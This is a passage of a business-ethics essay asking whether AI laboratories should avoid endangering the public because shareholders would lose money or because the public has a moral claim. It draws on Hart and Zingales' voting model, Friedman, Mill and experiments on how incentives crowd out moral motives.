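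Broccardo and colleagues assume that a concerned shareholder cares equally about everyone the firm affects, anywhere in the world. They acknowledge that real people tend to care more about their own communities. Suppose, then, that $60 million of the $300 million in harm would fall on the shareholders' fellow citizens and $240 million on foreigners. A shareholder gives her fellow citizens, including the other shareholders, a weight of *λ*, and gives foreigners a weight of *μ*. If her own stake is tiny, she votes yes when

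*λ*($60 million − $100 million) + *μ* × $240 million > 0,

that is, when *μ* is more than a sixth of *λ*. This is a fairly easy condition to meet. Someone who cares a fifth as much about a foreigner as about a neighbour would still vote for the safeguard.

But if *μ* is zero, she ignores the $240 million. She weighs only the $60 million benefit to her fellow citizens against the $100 million cost to them, so she votes no, and the more she cares about them, the more firmly she opposes the safeguard. She would vote the same way if the harm to foreigners were $240 billion. Foreigners' interests still count only indirectly, now through the shareholder's sympathy rather than through share prices.

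The interests of future people can go uncounted in the same way. A shareholder who cares only about people alive today has no reason to support a safeguard whose whole benefit comes after 2126. The theory doesn't require discounting future people's interests, since a shareholder can care about people in the next century as much as about her contemporaries. But her concern won't affect the outcome if the holders of 51 per cent of the votes care nothing for future people.

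### What investors will pay for

Experiments suggest that many investors care about others, though not quite as the model assumes. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) recruited members of a Dutch association of private investors and asked them to choose between two funds with the same past returns and risk. One fund also saved a stated amount of carbon dioxide. The researchers varied the fees to find how much extra each person would pay for that fund, and they invested a real €1,000 for ten participants chosen at random.

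In an experiment by Heeb and colleagues, one group of investors saw a fund that saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide, and another saw one that saved five tonnes. Among the 196 investors in the final sample, the first group would pay €42.49 extra on average and the second €48.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Afterwards, 95 per cent could recall the exact saving, so they had not overlooked it. When the researchers offered other investors a fund with higher past returns instead, a tenfold increase in the advantage raised what they would pay from €12.82 to €121.22. Wealthy investors who specialise in social impact were just as insensitive to the amount of carbon saved. When investors saw a larger and a smaller saving side by side, they would pay only 28 per cent more for ten times the saving. Heeb and colleagues think people were paying mainly for the good feeling of choosing the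 greener fund.

Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, auctioned shares in made-up companies to people they recruited online, who bid with real money. Some companies gave part of their profits to charity, and others reduced gifts that a charity was due to receive. Participants valued each dollar that a company gave to charity or took from it at about 61 cents, and doubling the amount doubled the effect on their bids. In one version the charity received its money whoever bought the share, and in another only if the participant bought it, but bids did not differ materially between the two. People would pay more to own a generous company even when their purchase did not benefit the charity.

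The two experiments had different results on whether the size of the benefit matters. Heeb and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the auction study, suggest that people can easily compare a dollar for charity with a dollar of their own, but few know what a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth. A vote on AI safety would probably be more like the carbon experiment, because shareholders would have no agreed estimate of the harm.

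This evidence gives the voting theory mixed support. A weight of 0.61 on harm to others would let our safeguard pass even the stricter test from 2017. But a voter who supports whatever sounds responsible might be as willing to spend $100 million on a safeguard that prevents $3 million of harm as on one that prevents $300 million. And someone who mainly wants to own a well-behaved company can satisfy her conscience by selling her shares, which does not reduce the danger. However, neither experiment asked anyone to vote, and a shareholder who intends to keep her shares might well vote to make the company one she is comfortable owning.

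Shareholders sometimes vote for social causes. In 2021, 81 per cent of DuPont's shareholders voted to ask it to disclose how much plastic it releases into the environment. Broccardo and colleagues report that 3 per cent of environmental and social proposals won a majority in 2016, compared with 20 per cent in the first half of 2021. Few votes on AI have come close to a majority. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, about 37 per cent voted for a union federation's request for a report on how the company uses AI and on any ethical guidelines it follows. Such proposals mostly ask for information and seldom bind the board, so votes on them don't show whether shareholders would accept a large loss to protect strangers.

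### Who casts the votes

A company normally gives each share one vote, so someone with a million shares has a million votes and the farmer has none. Since rich households own most of the stock, their moral concerns get most of the weight in these votes. Rich people may be as kind as anyone else, but they are less likely to know someone who would die in an epidemic in a poor country.

Ordinary investors don't cast most of their shareholder votes themselves. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage other people's savings and together hold more than 20 per cent of the average S&P 500 company. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*, a paper in political philosophy, argues that this gives them illegitimate political power, since no institution checks it and no democratic process authorises it. They use much of it in private. In 2022 BlackRock had almost 4,000 meetings and other exchanges with companies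 about how they were run, and Vanguard had almost 2,000, but researchers have no dataset that shows what the asset managers asked for.

This objection is strongest where reasonable people disagree, for example about how much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines. It is weaker when a fund manager asks a laboratory to stop endangering people who gain nothing from the risk, because nobody needs a democratic mandate to ask for that. But fund managers can also stop pressing for caution. BlackRock supported 47 per cent of environmental and social proposals in 2021 and about 4 per cent in 2024. It said many of the later proposals were too prescriptive or had little economic merit, but its clients' moral views can hardly have changed that much in three years.

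Hart and Zingales suggest three ways to make funds vote as their savers would wish. A fund could let savers cast the votes, perhaps by choosing among ready-made sets of voting guidelines, since nobody can study the ballots of several thousand companies. It could ask savers how they would vote and add up the answers. Or it could announce a policy in advance and let savers choose the fund that suits them. In their example, one fund would support any measure that cuts carbon emissions for less than $100 a tonne, and another would go up to $200. A fund could similarly promise to vote for AI safeguards that cost up to a stated amount per expected death prevented.

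Any of these would make fund managers more answerable to savers, but none would give a vote to people without savings. Voting also achieves little when one owner has most of the votes, as Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge about Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook. The same applies to Anthropic, because of the founders' special share.

Other critics worry about the shareholders who lose the vote. An article in ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago, asks whether voting would let one group of shareholders redistribute the company's resources at another's expense, and whether fear of this would make it more expensive for companies to raise money. Hart and Zingales reply that no outcome is neutral. If the concerned shareholders win, the others lose some profit, but if the concerned shareholders lose, they have to own a company that does something they object to. That seems a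 fair answer, though it concerns only what shareholders owe one another.

### Preferences that managers should refuse

Hart and Zingales suggest that directors could ask investors whether they would give up some of their returns to avoid selling tobacco to children. Mejia (2021), a business ethicist at Fordham University, objects that the sales would be wrong whatever investors answered. Shareholders have no right to sell tobacco to children themselves, so they can't appoint a manager to do it for them. He concludes that managers should serve only shareholders' ethically permissible preferences and are obliged to resist the others. This is close to Goodpaster's argument that investors can't authorise what they have no right to do.

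Mejia argues that managers should also refuse to do some things that are legal. A social media company may break no law by promoting false and inflammatory posts, even when those posts help to provoke a massacre. He wants boards to set up ethics committees with outside members and real power, and to give employees a way to raise concerns. He would still let shareholders decide questions that deeply divide reasonable people, such as abortion. *Maximizing shareholder welfare* (Mejia and Bonaldi, 2025) extends the criticism to many of the theory's underlying assumptions and sets out principles that any account centred on shareholders would need in order to be ethically legitimate.

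The voting model shows why some such limit is necessary even if shareholders care about strangers exactly as much as themselves (a *λ* of 1). Suppose a safeguard would cost $300 million and save ten lives, which regulators would value at $100 million in total. These shareholders would vote against it. That may be defensible if the risk is spread thinly over people who also benefit from the laboratory's work. It is much harder to defend if the ten are villagers who get nothing in return, but the model gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on the totals.

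Competition creates a similar problem. If a rival would cause $250 million of the original $300 million in harm anyway, the $100 million safeguard prevents only $50 million of harm, and the same saintly shareholders reject it. In their 2017 paper, Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, and leave the question open. Most people would say a hired killer can't excuse himself by pointing out that somebody else would have taken the job.

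Mejia's proposal faces a practical difficulty because shareholders elect the directors who would have to overrule them. But if he is right in principle, shareholders' concerns no longer explain why a laboratory must not endanger the public. That limit applies whatever shareholders want, and their concerns affect only what the laboratory should do within it.

### A favour and a right

Suppose that a laboratory's shareholders are kind and well informed, and vote for the safeguard every year. Their votes protect the farmer as far as votes can, but she has no claim to that protection. If less sympathetic people acquire the shares, or the present owners grow tired of paying, the vote may go the other way. According to the theory, the managers would then be right to drop the safeguard, and the farmer could only hope that the shareholders would vote for it the next year.

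Broccardo and colleagues trace responsible investing back to 1758, when, as they tell it, the Quakers of Philadelphia required their members to give up slaveholding. They point out that the Quakers rejected slavery on principle, without weighing its harms against its benefits. If slaveholders had instead voted each year on whether to free the people they owned, those people would have had good reason to object to the vote even in a year when it went in their favour. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of power over others domination. Someone with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master staying kind.

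Many shareholders would vote for the safeguard because they believe the laboratory has no right to risk the farmer's life. Under the theory, this belief is one more preference to weigh against other shareholders' preference for a larger dividend. But a shareholder who holds it thinks the laboratory should protect the farmer even if most shareholders vote against doing so. Her reason for voting yes is a duty to the public, and a supporter of the theory can count her vote without accepting that reason.

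Hart and Zingales could grant most of this, because they have a narrower aim. They assume that companies should act for their shareholders and ask what that involves. They don't try to explain why poisoning a river is wrong, or offer shareholder voting as a replacement for law. They think shareholders could safely leave managers to pursue profit if governments made every firm pay for all the harm it did. Voting matters where governments have failed to do this, as they often do when the harm crosses borders or is hard to describe in a regulation. On this view, the law should be the farmer's main protection, and shareholders' consciences are a backup.

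They can also argue that if shareholders are selfish and vote for profit, the farmer will be no worse off than under managers who pursue profit anyway, and that she will be better off if shareholders care about other people. This is a strong reply to anyone who would rather have managers assume that investors want only money. It would be weaker if a laboratory treated a vote as permission and told the families of the dead that 60 per cent of its shareholders had approved the risk.

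Hart and Zingales argue that shareholders should have votes because they are the most vulnerable of the groups a company deals with. Workers, customers and lenders have contracts or can take their business elsewhere, while a shareholder can only sell at whatever price the market offers. The farmer has no contract with the laboratory and no shares to sell, so if vulnerability entitles people to a say, she has a better claim to one than any shareholder.

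## Whether the reason matters if the firm holds back anyway

The farmer outside the village may not care why a laboratory spares her life, as long as it does. If investors' fear of losing money can make the laboratory cautious, objecting to that fear seems perverse. Campaigners also have to work with existing boards. A director who would be bored by a lecture on moral claims may well read two pages on portfolio losses, and if he votes to halt a training run because of them, the people it would have killed will survive.

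### A rescuer who hopes to be paid

Mill defends this attitude to motives in *Utilitarianism*. He argues that a man who saves someone from drowning acts rightly, whether he does it from duty or in the hope of a reward. His motive affects only what we should think of him. Mill estimates that 99 percent of our actions have motives other than duty, and he sees nothing wrong with this as long as duty doesn't forbid them. In his view, critics who insist that we also act from a feeling of duty confuse a rule about what we should do with a motive for doing it.

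A board may therefore do right by halting a dangerous run for its investors' sake, even if it earns less moral credit than it would by halting for the public's. But Mill can call the paid rescuer's act right only because Mill has a separate account of why rescuing people is right, one that doesn't depend on the reward. His standard is the happiness of everyone concerned, with no extra weight for the person who acts, so it counts the drowning man's life directly, and the farmer's too. Mill's view of motives allows a board to act for the sake of its investors' money, but it doesn't support the claim that the run would be wrong because of the risk to that money.

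A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected to the example of the drowning man. Suppose a tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out to torture him. Davies doubted that anyone would call this rescue morally right. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. An intention is what someone wills to do. The tyrant wills to rescue his enemy and then torture him, so the rescue is only the first step in something far worse than letting him drown. A motive is the feeling that makes someone will an act, and Mill held that it doesn't affect the act's morality "when it makes no difference in the act".

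That condition matters for AI firms because a laboratory has to decide again with every new model, whereas a rescue is over in minutes. One board may intend to hold back for as long as caution is profitable, and another for as long as people are in danger. Both begin by holding back, but their plans differ, and by Mill's distinction that is a difference of intention, so it affects whether they are acting rightly as well as what we should think of the directors. A plan to be careful while it is profitable is much less wicked than a plan to torture someone, and nobody will suffer from it if recklessness never becomes profitable. But the farmer has good reason to ask which plan the laboratory is following before she relies on it.

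Mill also thought that most people need not worry about the good of society as a whole, because they can affect only a few others. But he thought that people whose actions affect society in general should make a habit of considering it. A director who votes on releasing a model that could start an epidemic is plainly one of these people.

### Agreeing about losses

People often find it easier to agree about losses than about morality, and a board that has to decide within days can't wait for its directors to settle their ethical disagreements. A utilitarian, a follower of Narveson and someone who believes in the final value of humanity could argue for years about the training run that risked extinction but promised new medicines. They would still quickly agree that an attack on payment systems would be expensive. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for an American commission on medical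 research in the 1970s, noticed that its members often agreed on what to recommend and disagreed only when they explained why.

People agree that losses to investors would be bad, which is a good reason to mention them, but they don't agree that the losses settle what the firm should do. The premise that managers should put investors first is among the most disputed claims in business ethics. People may also disagree about how large the losses are, since the cost of a distant catastrophe depends heavily on the discount rate.

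Directors who want a reason they can all accept can find one with much wider support than the share price. Kantians, utilitarians, contractualists, followers of the major religions and most people with no moral theory think it is wrong to gamble with the lives of a great many people who haven't agreed to it and get nothing in return. They disagree about harder questions, such as how to count people who would never be born, but they agree that it is wrong to knowingly release a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

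### Friedman's unelected tax collector

A manager may accept that the danger is a moral matter and still doubt that dealing with it is his job. Friedman (1970) gives the classic defence of this position in *A Friedman doctrine*, a *New York Times* essay. He argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible. If the executive holds down prices to fight inflation, cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interests require, or hires unemployed people instead of better qualified workers, he is spending money that belongs to stockholders, customers or employees. In effect, he taxes them and decides how to spend the money, although nobody has elected him.

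Friedman also doubts that the executive would spend the money well, since knowing how to make a product doesn't make anyone an expert on inflation. He expects the stockholders to fire the executive.

On this view, a director who delays a profitable model for the sake of strangers has used the shareholders' money to support a cause of her own. If she can show that the delay protects the shareholders' money, the objection no longer applies. This is a large part of why the investor argument appeals to people who run companies.

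But Friedman sets limits that both his admirers and his critics tend to forget. He says executives should make money "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", which include ethical custom as well as law. One of the oldest of these customs forbids killing people for money. A manager who refuses to endanger a village is therefore observing a limit that also binds the shareholders, as Goodpaster argued, and is not taxing anyone.

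Friedman's essay ends with a narrower and more famous formula, that a company must stay within the rules of the game, meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud. But a laboratory could release a dangerous model without deceiving anybody. Friedman also treats cutting pollution by more than the law requires as charity with other people's money. Where there are few laws on AI, a firm could take that as permission to do little about safety.

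His deeper principles count against this reading. He admires markets because they rest on unanimity, by which he means that nobody can coerce anyone else and people take part only if they benefit. A laboratory that risks starting an epidemic risks the farmer's life without her consent, and she can't opt out. Someone who thinks that adding a few cents to a price is a tax only a legislature may impose should be far more troubled by a risk imposed on her life.

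Friedman rejects the argument that some problems are too urgent to leave to politics. He thinks people who say this have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. That may be a fair criticism of an executive who spends company money on a good cause. But an executive who declines to put people in danger hasn't imposed anything on them, so he doesn't need their democratic approval.

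Friedman's other objections are also much weaker here. An AI firm's directors may know little about inflation, but they know more than almost anyone about what their models can do. Friedman also accepts that owners may set up a company for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that its manager should then pursue that purpose. People who buy shares in a public benefit corporation can read its stated purpose in the prospectus, so by Friedman's theory, a director who pursues that purpose is doing what the owners hired her to do.

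Milton Friedman complains that companies often present self-interest as social responsibility. A large employer in a small town may pay for a park because it helps to attract staff, then call it a service to the community. Some people who make the investor argument may be doing the reverse. They fear that a catastrophe would kill people, but they talk about portfolios because they expect boards to listen to that.

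### Insurers, auditors and large customers

Some proposals for governing AI deliberately rely on self-interest. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) discusses four mechanisms. Insurers can charge more to cover a risky system, auditors can certify a safe one, large customers can write safety standards into their contracts, and investors can investigate a company before they put money in. A firm that neglects safety then pays more or sells less, without an official having to punish it. Similarly, when insurers raised premiums for commercial buildings in places prone to natural disasters, owners fitted new roofs to get better rates.

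Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*),

where *E*(*X*) is the average return the investor expects, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely the return might vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation. (This *λ* has nothing to do with the weight that shareholders gave to other people's interests in the voting model.) Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million from an AI system, with a *σ* of $20 million and a *λ* of 0.2. The system is worth $6 million to it. A safeguard that halves the variation raises that to $8 million, so the company would pay up to $2 million for the safeguard. If enthusiasm for AI lowers *λ* to 0.05, as Tomei and colleagues think it tends to during a boom, the same safeguard is worth only $500,000.

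The company has an incentive to be careful, but the formula contains only its own returns. Tomei and colleagues point out that *E*(*X*) leaves out externalities unless somebody adds them. They don't claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society, and they want these mechanisms to work alongside regulation.

Other people's losses usually enter a firm's financial calculations because the law makes the firm pay for them. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs its victims $10 billion. If courts would make the laboratory pay, a fair insurance premium is $10 million a year before the insurer's expenses, and a safeguard that halves the risk saves $5 million a year. If courts wouldn't make it pay, the laboratory has no liability to insure, and the safeguard saves it nothing. So the financial incentive exists because a court or legislature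 has already decided that the laboratory must compensate the people it injures. A market-based scheme like this depends on an obligation to the public and can't explain why that obligation exists.

### An incentive and a justification

A man who has been drinking may take a taxi home because he is afraid of losing his licence. That fear is his incentive, but the law is justified because drunk drivers kill people. Legislators choose the penalty to prevent those deaths, and would look for another if drivers stopped fearing it. Someone who thought the risk to the driver's licence was the justification would have no objection to drunk driving by a person who had already lost his licence.

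Investors' losses can be an incentive for an AI firm in the same way. Mill's view of motives, the ease of agreeing about losses and the proposals of Tomei and colleagues all support using losses like this, but none of them shows that the losses are the justification for holding back. Friedman comes closer, since he thinks a manager's primary responsibility is to the owners, but he places that responsibility within law and ethical custom. Anyone who uses the losses only as an incentive also needs some other idea of what the firm ought to do, or they couldn't tell when the incentive had failed. If a reckless run becomes good for investors, they can say the incentive needs to change, whereas anyone who treats the losses as the justification has to say the run should go ahead.

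A sensible defender may accept this distinction and recommend using both reasons. Telling a board that a catastrophe would be both wrong and financially ruinous seems bound to work at least as well as telling it only that a catastrophe would be wrong. This assumes that the financial reason doesn't weaken the moral one, an assumption that psychologists and economists have tested in other settings. They say a financial incentive "crowds out" people's moral or personal motives when it weakens them.

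### Late parents

The best-known example comes from Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, most of them with about 35 children. The centres closed at four, and if parents were late, a teacher had to wait with the children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, which they chose at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and the researchers kept counting for another four. Their data give these averages:

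| Late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The popular explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher from going home, until the fine let them buy her time cheaply. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Parents could infer from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini don't expect every fine to have this effect, and think a very large one would probably keep everybody punctual.

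To separate these explanations, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants owed nothing if they failed, while others had to pay the partner a small or a proportionate sum. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the charge made selfish participants more reliable and public-spirited ones less so. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, so that nobody could regard it as buying the partner's help, it strengthened the public-spirited participants' willingness to keep their agreement.

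A French town has had similar success with a fine that parents could hardly mistake for a price. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes how Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell by nearly 40 per cent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. It said little about the cost, which was only about €9,000 a year. The mayor told the council about a parent who arrived an hour late without apologising, after staff had seen them shopping.

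However, the fine in Asnières also rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases. There was no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation and how much from the tougher penalty. In online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, people have said a fine would make them more punctual, but it is easier to say this than to arrive on time.

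### Words about money

Warning a board about portfolio losses is an attempt to persuade rather than a fine, so experiments on persuasion are a closer comparison. Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning*, tested different reasons for checking tyre pressure, which saves fuel and reduces emissions. They asked 98 Dutch drivers to imagine a sign that encouraged the check either to save money or to protect the environment. On a seven-point scale, the drivers expected to feel slightly better about complying with the environmental sign (5.66 against 5.15), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second study, 51 students compared the two signs directly and also preferred the environmental one.

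The researchers then put up signs at a petrol station in Virginia on 22 days, offering coupons for a free tyre check. Customers took 11 coupons when the sign mentioned the environment, 7 when it gave only neutral information, 5 when it mentioned safety and none when it mentioned money. Based on the researchers' estimate of how many people looked at the signs, about 125 noticed the one about money. The environmental sign did not do significantly better than the neutral one, so the clearest result is that appealing to money worked worse than making no appeal.

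The result is striking, but it rests on only 23 coupons. The drivers in the first study did care about money, since they rated a small cut in fuel costs as slightly more worthwhile than an equal cut in emissions. Bolderdijk and colleagues suggest that people would rather see themselves as green than greedy, and that appealing to a small saving makes this harder. They expect financial appeals to work better when the benefit is large and people don't already know about it, as with home insulation. An investor's loss in an AI catastrophe would certainly be large.

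Employees often have to persuade a manager to spend money on a social issue, which is closer to the situation in an AI firm. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) reports three surveys and an experiment on this (some details are in Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*). One survey asked 141 working adults about times they had raised a social issue with management, and another covered 88 pairs of employees and managers. Employees did best when they used moral language and tied it to the company's own values or mission. Economic language was less effective, as was moral language without that link, which Mayer thinks may backfire by making the issue look irrelevant to the company. The surveys suggested that successful appeals worked by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing.

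These surveys can't show that the language caused the success, because employees may save moral language for managers who are likely to agree. Michigan Ross also describes an experiment with the opposite result. When 170 adults imagined they were supervisors and read arguments for a green technology, the economic case persuaded them more than the moral one. Mayer suggests they were acting as they thought managers should. This account is hard to reconcile with the paper, which counts its one experiment as evidence for moral language.

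None of this research tests how the argument sounds to the people it is about. *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) does, in six studies of the reasons companies give for wanting a diverse workforce. The first analysed the Fortune 500 and found that companies give a business case (diversity improves performance) far more often than a fairness case (diversity is the right thing to do). In the next four, 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, two groups of job seekers in science and technology (371 and 509 people) and 480 African American students read one kind of statement or the other. Members of the underrepresented groups expected to feel less at home in a company that gave the business case, and the LGBTQ+ professionals were less attracted to working there as a result. Among the 371 job seekers, this was true of women but not of men. The sixth study, with 1,019 people,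 repeated the test on African American students with a smaller change of wording and also tested white participants.

People who read the business case apparently minded that the company wanted them for what they would add to its results. The farmer could have the same complaint about a laboratory that spares her for the sake of an index fund, though she can't go elsewhere as the job seekers could. The studies measured how applicants felt, not whether companies that make the business case become less committed to diversity. Catalyst's *How to Talk About Diversity With Employees to Achieve Your Company's Objectives*, a survey of 6,800 employees in 11 countries, found that nearly half wanted their organisation to use both the business case and fairness. Among those who preferred one, more than twice as many chose fairness.

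### When incentives crowd out moral motives

Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012) reviewed fifty experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* and found that incentives often reduced people's moral or generous motives and less often strengthened them. More recent evidence is more favorable to incentives. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reports that in many cases they encourage people to help others, and do so cheaply. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conservation. Payments increased conservation on average, and after they stopped, people did not conserve less than they would have if they had never been paid. Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that weaknesses in the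 experiments make it uncertain how widely these results apply.

The results may depend on whether doing the same thing unpaid would show generosity. Someone who collects money for a charity without pay is plainly doing it for others, and a small payment makes that less clear. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students who received a little money for collecting donations raised less than students who received nothing, while those who received a non-monetary reward raised more than either group. But Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025), in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, argue that payment doesn't have this effect when motives are already mixed. People get vaccinated to protect themselves as well as others, so even an unpaid vaccination doesn't prove generosity. Their experiments support this argument.

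Most of the evidence from vaccination agrees with them. *Incentives to Vaccinate* describes a field experiment with 5,324 people in which a guaranteed $20 raised uptake by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run, with no bad effects on later vaccination. But *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults in which one in seven were willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined when the researchers asked them to consider being paid. Mentioning payment also lowered participants' belief that the vaccine was safe by 9 percentage points. They may have reasonably wondered why anyone would pay people to take something harmless, rather than lost moral motivation.

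People at an AI firm also have mixed motives for caution. A catastrophe could kill the firm's staff and ruin its owners as well as harm strangers, so people would not take a halted training run as proof of pure altruism. If Kornhauser and colleagues are right about vaccination, mentioning investors may do little to weaken any moral motives the directors have.

### From a car park to a boardroom

None of these participants was deciding as a director of an AI company. A parent in Haifa decided alone, many times, with $2.70 at stake, while a board decides as a group, with lawyers in the room, and may face only a few decisions of this importance in a decade. The experiments also mostly add a financial reason where people had thought little about one, whereas a campaigner who mentions shareholders to directors is raising something they already consider at every meeting. Perhaps directors have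 no moral motive left for the argument to displace, or perhaps they have long since learned to keep moral and financial reasons apart, but the studies don't show which.

A 1999 experiment by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick comes somewhat closer. Participants played managers in a polluting industry that had agreed to cut its emissions. Those who faced a weak system of inspections and fines were less likely to keep the agreement than those who faced no fines, and more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. If something similar happened at an AI lab, its safety staff might start out asking whom a model could kill and end up asking how much an incident would cost the firm. Both questions often lead to the same decision, so the change might go unnoticed until they led to different ones. But the participants were only playing managers, and nobody's career or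 life depended on what they chose.

The evidence is therefore too weak to show that campaigners harm their cause by mentioning investors, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that a second reason can only help. It also suggests how to bring investors up. Asnières told parents why lateness was unfair to the staff before charging them for it, and the employees in Mayer's surveys succeeded when they connected a moral reason to the company's stated values. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to benefit humanity, so an engineer at either company could tell the board that a training run might kill the people the company is supposed to benefit, and then add that this would also cost the shareholders a fortune. If the directors ask only about the shareholders, she will have learned that they are acting on the financial reason.
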